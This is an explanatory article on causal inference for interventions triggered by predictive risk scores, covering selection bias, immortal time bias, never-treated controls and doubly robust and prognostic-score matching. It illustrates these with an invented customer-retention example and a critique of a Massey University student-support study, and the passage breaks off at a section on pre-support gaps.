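# Estimating the effect of interventions triggered by AI risk scores from observational logs

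## When a risk score decides who is treated: the terms and the timing problem

A risk score is a model's estimate, updated over time, of how likely a bad outcome is for one person, account or message. Hospitals use risk scores to find inpatients who are about to deteriorate, universities to find students who may drop out, and online platforms to find comments that break the rules. When the score reaches a trigger threshold, the system usually either acts by itself or asks a human to act. A model can rank patients almost perfectly and still trigger a response that helps none of them, so an accurate score doesn't show that the action works. A randomised trial would be the cleanest test of the action, but often nobody has run one and the only evidence is a log of scores, actions and outcomes.

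An imaginary subscription company scores its 10,000 customer accounts every Monday. The score is the estimated probability that the account will cancel within four weeks. An account that scores 0.3 or above enters a queue, and the retention team is supposed to escalate it by phoning the customer. The team never gets through the whole queue. It also phones a few customers with low scores because an account manager has a hunch about them. After some months, the company has a record of scores, calls and cancellations, and it wants to know whether the calls prevented any cancellations.

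### The missing half of the comparison

Each account on a given Monday has two possible results, which statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result over the next four weeks if the team phones, and Y(0) is the result if it doesn't. Each equals 1 if the customer cancels and 0 if the customer stays. The effect of the call on that account is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody ever observes because the team either phones or doesn't.

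Averages are more tractable. For a system that is already running, the natural one is the effect on the treated, meaning the average effect among the accounts that the team did escalate. With A = 1 marking an escalated account, it is

E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1].

The log contains the first term but not the second, which is how the escalated accounts would have fared without a call. The analyst has to estimate the second term from accounts that got no call, so the result depends on which of those accounts are comparable to the escalated ones.

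An analyst can compare accounts using the propensity score, the probability of being treated (here, phoned by the team) given everything recorded before treatment. It differs from the risk score, which estimates the chance that a customer cancels, though in a system like this one the risk score largely determines the propensity score. Among accounts with the same propensity score, those the team phoned and those it didn't have similar recorded histories on average, so those histories no longer explain a difference in cancellations. An analyst can also model the outcome directly, or combine that model with the propensity score in a doubly robust estimator, which is right in large samples if either model is right.

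All of this requires overlap, the condition that units with the same recorded history could have been either treated or untreated. Estimating the effect on the treated requires only that every kind of account the team phones sometimes goes without a call. The company's team meets this requirement by accident because it is too overworked to phone every account. An automated system that phoned every account scoring above 0.3 and none below would violate it. The log must also contain the information the team acted on. If something missing from the log affects both whether an account is called and whether it cancels, there is unmeasured confounding, which no model fitted to the log can remove.

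### Selection by the score

A raw comparison can go badly wrong, as this invented example shows. On one Monday, 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts score above the threshold. Without a call, 40% of these would cancel within four weeks, as would 10% of the other 9,000. Suppose calls reduce these rates to 30% and 8%, respectively. The team reaches 800 of the high-scoring accounts and phones 200 of the low-scoring ones.

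Of the 1,000 escalated accounts, 256 (25.6%) cancel, compared with 960 (10.7%) of the 9,000 others. A manager who mistook this difference for the effect of calling would shut down the programme, even though it saved 84 accounts.

The raw difference equals the effect on the treated plus a selection term, E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0], which is the gap that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had been phoned. Here the effect is −8.4 percentage points and the selection term is +23.3, so the raw difference is +14.9. The selection term tends to be larger when the model is better at finding accounts in trouble, so an accurate score can make a useful action look worse.

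Comparing accounts within each score band corrects this. Among high-scoring accounts, the cancellation rates are 30% with a call and 40% without; among low-scoring accounts, they are 8% and 10%. Weighting those two differences by the 800 high-scoring and 200 low-scoring accounts that the team phoned recovers the −8.4. Weighting them by all 10,000 accounts instead gives −2.8, the average effect of phoning every customer. Both estimates assume that the team chose whom to phone more or less at random within each score band. If the 800 were the customers who had sounded angriest on their last support call, and the log has no field for tone of voice, the 200 high-scoring customers the team didn't phone were already less likely to cancel, and the comparison would understate the effect of the calls.

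Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, note that it may be worse when an intervention is compared with no intervention than when two drugs are compared, since patients on either drug had a reason to be treated. Evaluations of risk-score systems usually compare an intervention with no intervention, which also makes it hard to decide when follow-up should start.

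### Immortal time

In a randomised trial, each participant is eligible, enters a group, and begins to accumulate outcomes at the moment of randomisation. This moment is called time zero. A study of logs also needs a time zero from which to count each unit's outcomes, and this should also be when the unit becomes eligible and when the analyst assigns it to a group. For an escalated account, the Monday of the call is an obvious choice. An account that nobody phoned has no call date, so the analyst has to pick a Monday for it.

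Starting every account's clock on the first Monday in the log and sorting accounts by whether they ever got a call biases the comparison, because an account has to be open for the team to phone it. A customer who gets a call in week 8 cannot have cancelled in weeks 1 to 7. Those seven weeks are immortal time, meaning follow-up during which a unit could not have had the outcome and still be counted in its group. A customer who cancels in week 2, before any call, goes into the uncalled group by default, so early losses accumulate in that group.

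Suissa, in *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008), writes that the bias was first identified in the 1970s, in studies of whether heart transplants prolonged life. Candidates who died waiting for a donor heart counted as patients without a transplant, while those who received one had necessarily survived the wait. Suissa wrote the paper because the same error had reappeared in studies of medicines, several of which reported that drugs were extraordinarily effective at preventing illness and death.

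So immortal time usually makes the action look better than it is, while selection by the score usually makes it look worse. A real log may contain both biases, and they can partly cancel, so a modest, believable estimate is not evidence that either is absent. The direction of immortal time bias also depends on the outcome. Economists see the reverse effect when they evaluate job training. Some unemployed people never enter a programme because they find work first, so the never-trained group includes these early successes and training looks worse than it is.

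In 2016, Hernán, Sauer and colleagues traced immortal time bias to a failure to align the start of follow-up, eligibility and treatment assignment, rather than to the time itself, as the name suggests. Hernán and other co-authors later developed this into a structural account with two mechanisms, which *Immortal time bias from selection* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2025) builds on. In the first mechanism, the analyst assigns units to groups using information from after time zero, as the company does when it sorts accounts by whether they ever got a call. In the second, the groups are clear at time zero, but the analyst applies an eligibility rule afterwards. The company would do this if it started follow-up at the call and then dropped every account with less than four weeks of later activity, reasoning that a call needs time to work.

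The second mechanism gets less attention, and it can bias even a randomised trial. Gonçalves and Suzuki construct a hypothetical trial in which 52% of treated patients die within a week of admission, against 82% on placebo, a true effect of −30 percentage points. If the investigators analyse only patients who survived the first three days, the estimated effect shrinks to −24. This restriction excludes the benefit that came in those three days. It also makes the two groups differ despite the randomisation, because the treated survivors include patients who would have died early on placebo, and the placebo survivors include some whom the treatment would have killed early. The −24 therefore compares different sets of patients, whereas the effect among those who would have survived the three days either way is −20 in this example.

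Researchers disagree somewhat about what kind of error immortal time is. An older description treats it as a bookkeeping error, in which the analyst credits untreated days to the treated group and can fix the problem by reassigning them. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (2026), which deals with stem-cell transplants for leukaemia, suggests that the striking phrase "immortal time" has encouraged this reading. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, argue that the error stems from a difference between people who survive until treatment and those who don't, which reassigning days doesn't remove. Their example is whether winning a Nobel Prize lengthens life. Scientists wait years between the discovery and the prize, and only those still alive can win. Starting the winners' clock at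 the prize and the other scientists' clock at their discovery would remove the immortal years from the calculation, but survival would still determine who counts as a winner.

These mistakes are common in good journals. *Risk of bias in observational studies using routinely collected data* (Nguyen, Engleton and colleagues, 2021) examined 77 treatment studies published in leading medical journals between June 2018 and June 2020. In 19 of them (25%), eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up did not line up, and another six reported their timing too vaguely to tell. Seven of the 19 assigned patients to groups after follow-up had started, and seven applied eligibility rules after treatment had begun. Most of the rest started follow-up when patients were already on treatment, which misses early harms. Fourteen of the 19 offered no remedy, and the other five used an inadequate one.

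The results were worse in a survey of 200 drug studies from 2022. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, report that 70% of the studies had at least one bias that the researchers had introduced themselves. Hansford's 2026 article puts the figure from the same survey above 75%. The sample was not confined to leading journals, which may partly explain the worse results.

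Nguyen and colleagues did not estimate how much the misalignment had changed anyone's conclusions, but it can change them completely. Hansford and colleagues describe a study in which people who had taken statins for more than four years appeared to have less than a quarter of the odds of lung cancer of people who took none (an odds ratio of 0.23). The study had sorted people by how long they eventually took the drug and included people who were already taking it at the start. When other researchers classified people only by what was known at each starting point, they found that statins made no difference to the risk of cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur in two groups, was 1.02.

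### Ten weeks of calls that do nothing

A small calculation isolates the timing problem. Suppose the company's calls have no effect, and the team ignores the scores and phones accounts at random. Each week it phones 10% of the active accounts it has not yet phoned. Then 10% of all active accounts leave, whether or not they have been phoned. This continues for ten weeks.

Of 10,000 accounts, 3,487 (35%) are still active at the end. The team escalated 4,623 accounts at some point, and 2,271 (49%) of those remain. Of the 5,377 it never escalated, 1,216 (23%) remain. The phone call has no effect, yet it appears to have more than doubled retention. This example has no selection by risk and no unmeasured confounding. The whole gap arises because an account that left in week 1 had only one chance to get a call, while an account that stayed to the end had ten.

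The obvious correction is to start follow-up at the time of the call. Of the 1,000 accounts that the team phones in week 1, 656 (66%) remain four weeks later. Of the 9,000 accounts that are active in week 1 but not phoned that week, 5,905 (also 66%) remain after the same four weeks, so the comparison no longer shows the spurious benefit.

The useless call again appears to raise four-week retention by 16 percentage points if the controls are only the accounts that the team never phones in the ten weeks, instead of all 9,000. There are 5,377 such accounts, and 2,679 of them (50%) remain after four weeks. Restricting the controls this way can seem more careful because it keeps the control group free of any treatment.

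| Comparison | Escalated accounts still active | Control accounts still active |
|---|---|---|
| Ever against never escalated, everyone followed from week 1 for ten weeks | 49% | 23% |
| Escalated in week 1 against not yet escalated that week, followed for four weeks | 66% | 66% |
| Escalated in week 1 against never escalated in ten weeks, followed for four weeks | 66% | 50% |

Both groups in the last row start on the same Monday, but the stricter rule biases the comparison by removing controls that the team phones later. These make up 3,623 of the 9,000 controls, and 89% of them are still active at week 4. That share is high partly because 1,626 of them are phoned in week 5 or later and so must have been active at week 4. Removing all 3,623 leaves the control group with too few accounts that stayed active.

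### Controls chosen by their future

The last two rows of the table differ only in the kind of control. A never-treated control is chosen because it received no treatment at any point in the study, including after time zero. A not-yet-treated control is untreated at time zero and may or may not be treated later. Choosing never-treated controls requires the analyst to look past time zero, which lets the outcome influence who gets into the study. *Conditioning on future exposure to define study cohorts can induce bias* (Lund, Horváth-Puhó and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule that cohort membership should depend on current exposure and never on future exposure.

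The size of the bias depends on how many controls later receive treatment. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (Morita, Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a simple case with two periods, a constant event rate and a treatment that has no effect, so the true hazard ratio is 1. If the analyst uses never-treated controls and counts them from their entry into the study, the estimated ratio is 1 minus the proportion of people who start treatment later. With 10% starting later the estimate is 0.9, and with half starting later it is 0.5. The company's figures fit the same formula. Forty per cent of the week-1 controls get a call later, and in the first week the never-escalated accounts leave at 16.7% against a true rate of 10%, which gives a ratio of 0.60. The bias from using never-treated controls would be small for a team that escalates one account in a hundred,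 but large for a team that escalates many.

Morita and colleagues also ran the comparison on Japanese insurance records. Among 148,118 people taking statins who had raised triglycerides (a blood fat), 3,366 added a second type of drug, a fibrate, at some point. The outcome was a heart attack or stroke. Starting follow-up at study entry for everyone gave a hazard ratio of 0.83, an apparent protective effect. Starting it at the first prescription for each fibrate user, and matching that user to somebody who was not on a fibrate the same number of months after entry, gave 1.18. Both analyses also matched people on propensity scores built from the same characteristics. Without the propensity score matching, the ratios were 0.71 and 1.30, so the choice of starting point changed the result more than adjusting for all the measured characteristics did. A third analysis, which followed users from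 the prescription and never-users from entry, gave 1.13. The formula predicts a result about this close to the aligned one when only 2% of people ever start the drug.

The estimate of 1.18 is probably also wrong. Randomised trials of the same combination found no significant change in risk, although their patients had diabetes. Fibrate users had much higher triglycerides than the others before matching, and doctors may have been responding to other signs of danger that are missing from the records. If so, correcting the timing removed a bias in the drug's favour and exposed another against it.

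Choosing controls from people still untreated at the moment of treatment is an old idea. *Matching with time‐dependent treatments* (Thomas, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1978 and counts 14 separately named versions across statistics, epidemiology, economics and medicine. All of them imitate a series of small experiments. Each time someone starts treatment, the analyst compares that person from then on with everyone who at that moment is still under observation, eligible and not previously treated. For the company, that means a new comparison every Monday. The same account can be a control in week 1 and an escalated account in week 4, so the margins of error have to allow for the repeated use of the same customers.

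Some not-yet-treated controls get the treatment during follow-up. *Matching methods for obtaining survival functions* (2020), which matches each treated patient to one who is alive and still untreated at that point, lists this among the method's complications. In the ten-week example, the team phones 22% of the week-1 controls before the end of week 4. If calls worked, some of the benefit would show up in the control group and the estimate would shrink. The comparison measures the effect of phoning now against not phoning this week and carrying on as usual. This is a narrower question than whether calls work at all, but it is close to the one the retention team faces each Monday.

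An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of a call compared with no call at all can stop following each control on the day the team calls it. This would be harmless in the example because the team phones at random. In a live system, the team usually calls a control because its score has just risen, so this method drops accounts just as they start to look likely to leave. The remaining controls are then less likely to leave than the full control group would have been without calls. The usual correction is to give extra weight to accounts that have similar histories but remain under observation, which works only if the log records what prompted the calls.

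The analyst also cannot simply adjust for each week's score in an ordinary regression. A good call may bring a customer back to the product and lower next week's score, which the team then uses in deciding whether to phone again. Thomas and colleagues point out that when earlier treatment affects the score and the score affects later treatment, the standard survival model with a treatment indicator that switches on over time is not valid. The problem does not arise in the same form in the imitation experiments, because each comparison uses only scores recorded before its own time zero. An account that the team phones on a given Monday at a score of 0.45 needs a control that is still active, has not yet been called, and had a score near 0.45 that same Monday.

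## Student support at Massey University: matching on the risk score

Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025), in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, looked for controls of this kind among university students. At Massey University in New Zealand, a model estimates every day how likely each undergraduate is to complete their degree, and a support team uses the estimate when choosing whom to contact. The researchers compared 1,859 students the team supported between 2022 and 2024 with similar students it didn't support. Nobody randomised the support, and randomised trials of student outreach are rare.

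Many Massey students could disengage without staff noticing. In an interview on the New Zealand Ministry of Education's *Massey University* page, James Collings, who manages the support programme, says that about 55% of the university's 25,000 students study at a distance and 60% study part time. His team searches a dashboard for warning signs, such as a student who hasn't logged in or has missed the first assessment. The team first sends emails and texts, then follows up, sometimes with a phone call from a coach. According to Massey's *Student achievement support* page, coaches offer academic advice, regular check-ins and referrals to other services, and students can opt out.

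The model was trained on about 250,000 past student records. Massey University's *How data enabled student support system was developed* lists its inputs, including age, admission route, grades, failed and withdrawn courses, unpaid fees and activity on the university's online learning site. The model estimates each student's probability of success, and the risk score is 1 minus that probability, so a student with a 40% chance of completing has a risk score of 0.6. In tests on students outside the training data, its predictions were right about 82% of the time. *A Prescriptive Learning Analytics Framework* (Susnjak, 2022) describes an earlier version that was right 92% of the time on a smaller set of records, where predicting that every student would complete was right 72% of the time.

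Massey has no fixed trigger threshold. The score is one of the main things the team considers, but staff decide whom to contact. This discretion helps with overlap, because two students with the same score may well get different treatment. It also lets staff act on information that isn't in the log.

### Students who have already stopped studying

A university often doesn't know when a student leaves, because many students stop working without telling anyone and stay on the enrolment list until the end of the year. Susnjak and colleagues call this "ghosting". They argue that a supported student was by definition active at the time of the contact, whereas an unsupported student who looks identical in the enrolment records may have left weeks earlier. This is a form of immortal time bias. The usual remedy is to restrict the controls to students who are still enrolled on the day of the contact,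 but that doesn't remove the bias here because students who have ghosted are still enrolled.

Suppose that support has no effect. Students who are still studying fail one course a year on average, and ghosts fail four. If all the supported students are still studying but 20 of every 100 controls have ghosted, the controls average 1.6 failures, and support appears to prevent 0.6 failures per student.

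The researchers' answer is to use the risk score as a detector. The model measures online activity relative to classmates, as a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the student's own figure, μ is the class average and σ is the standard deviation in the class. If the class has viewed 200 course pages on average, with a standard deviation of 60, a student who has viewed 80 has a z-score of −2. The model uses such figures for pages viewed, quizzes taken, assignments submitted and forum posts. A student who stops working falls further behind on all of them as classmates carry on, so the estimated probability of success should drop sharply. If the analyst then matches on the score from the month before the contact, a supported student who was still active should get a control who was also still active.

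How well matching removes ghosts depends on how strongly the score responds to a student's silence, and the model's largest inputs, such as programme, past grades and earlier failures, change more slowly. If matching removed only 15 of the 20 ghosts in the invented example, the remaining 85 controls would average 1.18 failures, and support that had no effect would still appear to prevent 0.18 failures per student. The supported students may also include ghosts, since the team looks for people who haven't logged in, and these would make the support look worse than it is.

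Vanacore, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use a related idea to evaluate on-demand tutoring inside a learning platform. Students ask for a tutor when they are stuck, so comparing them with students who didn't ask would understate the benefit of tutoring. The researchers use a model to estimate each student's mastery over time and adjust for that estimate before comparing results. In both studies, a prediction that changes from day to day captures part of the student's current state that fixed records would miss.

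### How the researchers chose the controls

The potential controls were never-treated students, meaning those in the same programmes and years with no recorded support during the study window. The researchers picked matches from this pool in several steps.

The researchers first froze each student's record at 31 December of the year before the support, so that support in, say, August couldn't have changed anything in it. The record holds past grades, courses passed, failed and dropped, credits earned and the share of the degree completed. The researchers added personal and programme details, including age, admission route, overdue fees and weekly hours of outside commitments. Only the risk score is more recent. The model produces it daily, and they smoothed it over a rolling month and used the value for the month before the support. Controls have no contact date, and the researchers don't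 explain which month they used for them.

Next they estimated each student's propensity score, written e(X) for a student with recorded history X. They used logistic regression, which models the logit of this probability, log[e/(1 − e)], as a weighted sum of the student's characteristics, including the risk score. They then discarded students whose propensity scores fell outside the range shared by both groups. For example, if supported students ranged from 0.05 to 0.90 and the others from 0.01 to 0.70, only students between 0.05 and 0.70 would remain.

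The study matched students within blocks of one degree programme and one mode of study, so a distance student in psychology could only have another distance student in psychology as a control. Programmes differ in difficulty and in how often students fail, and a single statistical model for the whole university might not capture these differences well.

Within a block, the researchers also required a control's propensity score to be close to the supported student's. The largest permitted gap, called a caliper, was 0.2 standard deviations of the logit of the propensity score. If that standard deviation were 1.2, the caliper would be 0.24, and a supported student with a propensity score of 0.20 could have controls with scores from about 0.16 to 0.24. For a supported student at 0.02, the range would be only about 0.016 to 0.025. A fixed gap of 0.04 on the ordinary scale would have let in controls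 up to three times as likely as that student to get support.

This width is a convention. Austin (2010), in *The performance of different propensity-score methods for estimating differences in proportions*, used it in simulations of 10,000 people each, where the true effect was known. When the treatment had no effect, bad outcomes were 18 percentage points more common among the treated before matching, and matching cut this difference to 0.1 points. But in those simulations the analyst had recorded every characteristic that mattered.

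Several students may pass the caliper, so the researchers ranked them by a composite distance. For a supported student i and a possible control j, it is

d = 0.25 × (Gower distance between i and j) + 0.75 × (difference between their risk scores).

The Gower distance averages the differences over all the recorded characteristics, and it can combine numbers, such as age, with categories, such as admission route. The risk score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one candidate is 0.02 away from the supported student on the risk score and has a Gower distance of 0.30, while a second is 0.15 away on the risk score and has a Gower distance of 0.10. Because the composite distance gives more weight to the risk score, it is 0.09 for the first candidate and about 0.14 for the second, so the first is the closer match. Equal weights would have reversed the order (0.16 against 0.125). Susnjak and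 colleagues chose the heavy weight on the risk score to keep ghosts out.

The choice of matching method can affect the estimated effect. The researchers describe an earlier evaluation of an automated advice tool for first-year biology students in western Canada, where the estimated effects were small and changed with the method.

Finally, each supported student was matched with up to two controls, the nearest by composite distance. The same control could be matched with several supported students (matching with replacement). This gives closer matches in small programmes but makes the estimates less precise, because they rest on fewer distinct people. The analysis excluded supported students who had no control inside the caliper.

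To check the matching, the researchers computed each characteristic's standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Every standardised difference was below 0.25, and most, including the one for the risk score, were below 0.10. Age and length of enrolment were among the less well balanced characteristics.

### The doubly robust formula

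Matching leaves small differences behind, so Susnjak and colleagues added a doubly robust estimator on top. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the standard formula. The average result if everyone were treated is

μ̂₁ = (1/n) Σ { m₁(Xᵢ) + [Aᵢ / e(Xᵢ)] × [Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ)] }.

Here m₁(Xᵢ) is the outcome model's prediction for person i under treatment, Aᵢ is 1 for a treated person and 0 otherwise, and Yᵢ is the actual outcome. The formula starts with the prediction for every person, then adds the prediction error, Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ), for those who were treated. Dividing that error by the propensity score lets each treated person stand in for similar people who went untreated. At a propensity score of 0.25, for instance, each treated person's error counts four times.

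The corresponding formula for the untreated result, μ̂₀, uses predictions m₀(Xᵢ) and weights (1 − Aᵢ) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)). The estimated effect is μ̂₁ − μ̂₀.

One group of people with identical recorded histories is enough to show why a single correct model suffices. Half of them are treated, so the true propensity score is 0.5, and their true average result under treatment is 10. If the outcome model guesses m and the propensity model guesses e, then in a large sample the formula gives

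m + (0.5 / e) × (10 − m).

| Outcome guess | Propensity guess | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) | 8 + 1 × 2 | 10 |
| 10 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 10 + 1.25 × 0 | 10 |
| 8 (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | 8 + 1.25 × 2 | 10.5 |

In the first row the outcome guess is 2 too low, but the shortfall shows up in the treated people's outcomes, and the correct weight adds back exactly 2. In the second row there is no shortfall, so the wrong weight multiplies zero. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* makes the same two-part argument for a yes-or-no outcome and a single recorded characteristic. In the third row the formula picks up the shortfall but adds back too much.

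The error of the estimate is (m − 10) × (1 − 0.5/e). The first factor comes from the outcome model and the second from the weighting model, so the error is zero if either model is correct. In the third row, the error is −2 × −0.25 = +0.5, which is smaller than the error from using either model alone. The outcome guess is off by 2, and weighting gives 12.5, which is off by 2.5.

*Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* warns that when both models are wrong, the combined estimate can be more biased than one from a simpler method. If the propensity guess in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the formula would give 8 + 2.5 × 2 = 13, which is further from the truth than the outcome guess of 8.

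In one set of Austin's simulations, the treatment reduced the risk of a bad outcome by 15 percentage points, but the raw comparison showed almost no effect. The doubly robust estimator recovered the 15 points even when its outcome model left out the four strongest predictors. Matching on the propensity score gave an estimate of 18 points. Austin suggests the difference may be because matching estimates the average effect on the treated rather than on everyone.

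Neither model helps with unmeasured confounding. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) lists the absence of unmeasured confounding as a requirement separate from having a correct model.

Susnjak and colleagues used a variant of the formula on the matched students. They fitted separate outcome models for supported students and controls, kept propensity scores between 0.10 and 0.90 so that nobody received an enormous weight, and multiplied each student's weight by the overall share of students in that student's group. They calculated margins of error with a bootstrap, redrawing the matched sample at random 999 times, recalculating the average each time, and taking the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

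### Matching on a prognostic score

"Doubly robust matching" has a second meaning, in which the matching itself provides the double protection. It depends on the prognostic score, as defined in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score* (Hansen, 2008). A prognostic score summarizes whatever in a person's recorded history predicts the outcome, whereas a propensity score summarizes whatever predicts treatment. The simplest prognostic score is the expected outcome without treatment, Ψ(X) = E[Y(0) | X].

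A mature part-time student with good grades and a school leaver with weaker grades but a lighter timetable might both be expected to fail 1.2 courses without support. Because this expected result is the same, either can serve as the other's control, even if the team is much more likely to contact one of them.

Antonelli, Cefalu and colleagues (2016), in *Doubly robust matching estimators for high dimensional confounding adjustment*, match on the propensity score and the prognostic score together. They prove that this works if either score is correct, provided that there is overlap and no unmeasured confounding. If the propensity score is correct, treatment is unrelated to recorded history among people with the same score, even when they are divided further by a faulty prognostic score. A correct prognostic score already contains all the information in recorded history about the untreated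 outcome, so also matching on a faulty propensity score doesn't introduce bias.

The proof first assumes that treatment has the same effect on everyone. If support helps some kinds of students more than others, estimating the average effect over all students requires a second prognostic score, for results under treatment. The untreated score is still enough to estimate the effect on the treated, because we already observe how those students fared with support and only need to estimate how they would have fared without it. Operators of systems like Massey's usually want to know the effect on the treated.

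Antonelli and colleagues designed the method for data with many recorded characteristics, possibly more than there are people. They estimate both scores with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and fit the prognostic model only to untreated people. In their simulations the method outperformed other doubly robust estimators, mainly because extreme propensity scores don't make its estimates unstable. A matched control counts the same whether its propensity score is 0.5 or 0.01, whereas weighting can multiply one person's result by a hundred.

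Epidemiologists have used prognostic scores for decades, calling them disease risk scores. According to *Use of Machine Learning to Compare Disease Risk Scores and Propensity Scores*, Miettinen introduced them in 1976. Researchers sometimes use an existing score. *Methods to Adjust for Confounding in Test-Negative Design COVID-19 Effectiveness Studies* mentions the Framingham score for heart disease and the APACHE score for intensive care patients as candidates. Researchers can also build a score from historical data, as *Dimension reduction and shrinkage methods for high dimensional disease risk scores* discusses. This suits a newly marketed drug, because few people have used it yet and a propensity score would have to be estimated from their data.

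Massey's risk score closely resembles these historical scores, because the model was trained on past students and condenses a long record into one prediction of how a student will fare. With a caliper on the propensity score and a 0.75 weight on the risk score, the Massey design comes close to matching on both scores in Antonelli and colleagues' sense, even before the doubly robust formula is applied.

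However, Massey's risk score is an imperfect prognostic score. A prognostic score should predict the outcome under study. Massey's model predicts completion of the whole degree, but the study's clearest result concerns courses failed in a single year. Two students with equal chances of graduating can have quite different chances of failing a course this year, for example if one is close to finishing and the other has just started. A prognostic score should also predict what happens without support. If the training records include students whom the team had helped, the prediction already includes some of the benefit of support, and a student who is likely to get help looks safer than they would be without it.

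### Fewer failed courses and higher grades

In the year of the support, supported students failed an average of 0.78 fewer courses than their controls (95% interval 0.17 to 1.34). Their cumulative mean grade was 8.8 points higher.

| Outcome at the end of the support year | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Courses failed that year | −0.78 | −1.34 to −0.17 |
| Courses withdrawn from that year | −0.19 | −0.47 to 0.11 |
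| Courses passed that year | 0.61 | −0.45 to 1.60 |
| Percentage of courses passed that year | 12.8 | −1.6 to 26.6 |
| Cumulative mean grade, points | 8.8 | 2.7 to 14.0 |
| Cumulative grade relative to class average, points | 7.4 | 2.4 to 11.9 |
| Cumulative courses failed | −3.6 | −5.3 to −1.9 |
| Percentage of the degree completed | 7.9 | −1.4 to 17.6 |

All of these differences favour the supported students, but only some of the intervals exclude zero. In the year of support, only the difference in failed courses is clear. The cumulative figures look stronger, but they also count the years before the support, and a one-year reduction of 0.78 failures can't explain a total gap of 3.6.

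The result for completion is uncertain. The interval runs from a slight loss to a gain of more than a sixth of a degree, so it fits a large benefit about as well as none. Susnjak and colleagues interpret the result with Activity Theory, a framework that treats people, their tools and the rules around them as one system. They describe the support as a "brake" on failure, and suggest that prerequisites, semester timetables and limits on course load stop students who avoid failing from graduating any sooner. That may be true, but the estimates don't show it, and the study measures progress at the end of the same year, which leaves little time for better results to speed up a degree.

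### Bounds on hidden bias

To test how sensitive the clearer results were to hidden factors, the researchers computed Rosenbaum bounds. These show how strongly a hidden factor would have to influence which student in a matched pair received support before the result could have arisen without any effect of the support. Gamma (Γ) measures the strength of that influence. At Γ = 1, both students were equally likely to be the one who received support. At Γ = 2.5, a hidden factor could have made one student's odds of support 2.5 times the other's, so either student's chance of being the supported one could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. The analyst assumes the worst case, in which the factor also predicts the outcome almost perfectly, and recalculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the support did nothing.

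As a simplified example, suppose that the supported student does better in 70 of 100 pairs and worse in 30. If support had no effect and there were no hidden bias, a split at least this favourable would occur about once in 25,000 tries. At Γ = 1.5, hidden bias could make the supported student do better 60% of the time even if support had no effect, and the probability rises to about 2.5%. At Γ = 2, the probability is more than a quarter, so a hidden factor of that strength could easily account for the whole result.

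Susnjak and colleagues used a version that also accounts for the size of each difference, and tried values of Γ from 1 to 2.5. The results for courses failed in the year, cumulative grade and grade relative to the class all remained statistically significant at 2.5. These results would therefore remain significant even if a hidden factor multiplied a student's odds of support by 2.5, as long as the pairs were otherwise well matched.

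Whether 2.5 is a lot depends on the hidden factor. Differences in motivation between otherwise similar students would rarely influence whom staff contact that strongly. Ghosting might, if coaches rarely manage to open a support case with someone who has already left. The bounds also apply only to statistical significance, not to the size of the effect, so a weaker hidden factor could account for much of the 0.78 and still leave the result significant.

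The researchers acknowledge that neither the bounds nor the doubly robust estimator can rule out unmeasured confounding, and that some ghost students may remain among the controls, because a student who has given up may still log in now and then. Freezing the records at the end of the previous year kept information recorded after the support from leaking into the analysis, but it also prevented the researchers from studying when in the year support works best, such as just before or just after a failed assessment.

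The estimates apply mostly to continuing students. The propensity model relies on past results, so the researchers excluded some first-year students and others with too little history, even though new students are an obvious group for such a programme to help.

The study also treats all support as a single intervention. The median student had one recorded case of support, and 137 students had more than one, but a case could be anything from a text reminder to sustained academic guidance. The estimate of 0.78 fewer failed courses averages over all of these, so Massey can't use it to decide whether to hire more coaches or send more texts. The researchers say the university has since begun recording the type of support in more detail.

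## Checks on the Massey estimate

Susnjak and colleagues estimated 0.78 fewer failed courses, and they published enough detail for a reader to test that estimate without the student records. They did not run the checks below, which use only their published figures and formulas. These checks can expose weak points but can't produce a corrected estimate.

### Controls who never got support

The study used only never-treated students as controls. A student whom the team first contacted in August 2024 therefore can't be a control for one it contacted in April 2024, even though the student contacted in August had no support in April.

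In the ten-week example, a rule like this made a useless phone call look helpful because it removed controls who had stayed long enough to get a call. The same can happen at Massey within a single year. Two unsupported students might look alike in April. One stops studying in May, fails four courses and never has a support case. The other carries on, struggles, gets help in August and fails one course. The rule leaves only the first available as a control.

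The rule can also make support look worse than it is. The team tends to contact students whose risk is rising, so excluding everyone it contacts later removes some students who were likely to do badly from the control pool. The published figures don't show which effect is larger, but neither seems huge, judging by the support log. The log contains 212 cases from 2022, 848 from 2023 and 1,486 from 2024. About 58% of the cases were therefore in the final year, when a potential control had only the rest of that year in which to get support and be excluded. The rule matters most for students the team supported in 2022, whose controls had to go without support while the number of cases per year grew sevenfold.

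Matching on recent activity is meant to address controls who had stopped studying before the contact. It can't correct for who leaves the control pool afterwards, because that depends on events after the score.

Even for that purpose, the controls' scores have to come from the right month, and the researchers don't say which month they used. They fitted the propensity model before matching, and the score was one of its inputs, so each control needed a score before it had a partner. That score could have come from the partner's month only if the researchers had built a separate comparison for each month, and they don't describe doing so.

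The date of the controls' scores could matter a good deal, because scores from either January or October would make support look better than it is. With January scores, a student who went silent in March would still pass as an active match for someone the team contacted in April. With October scores, a student contacted in April at a risk score of 0.6 could be matched to a control who was at 0.3 in April and reached 0.6 only after failing two courses.

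### A gap from before the support

The researchers report several outcomes both for the year of the support and cumulatively up to the end of that year. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the difference that had built up in earlier years.

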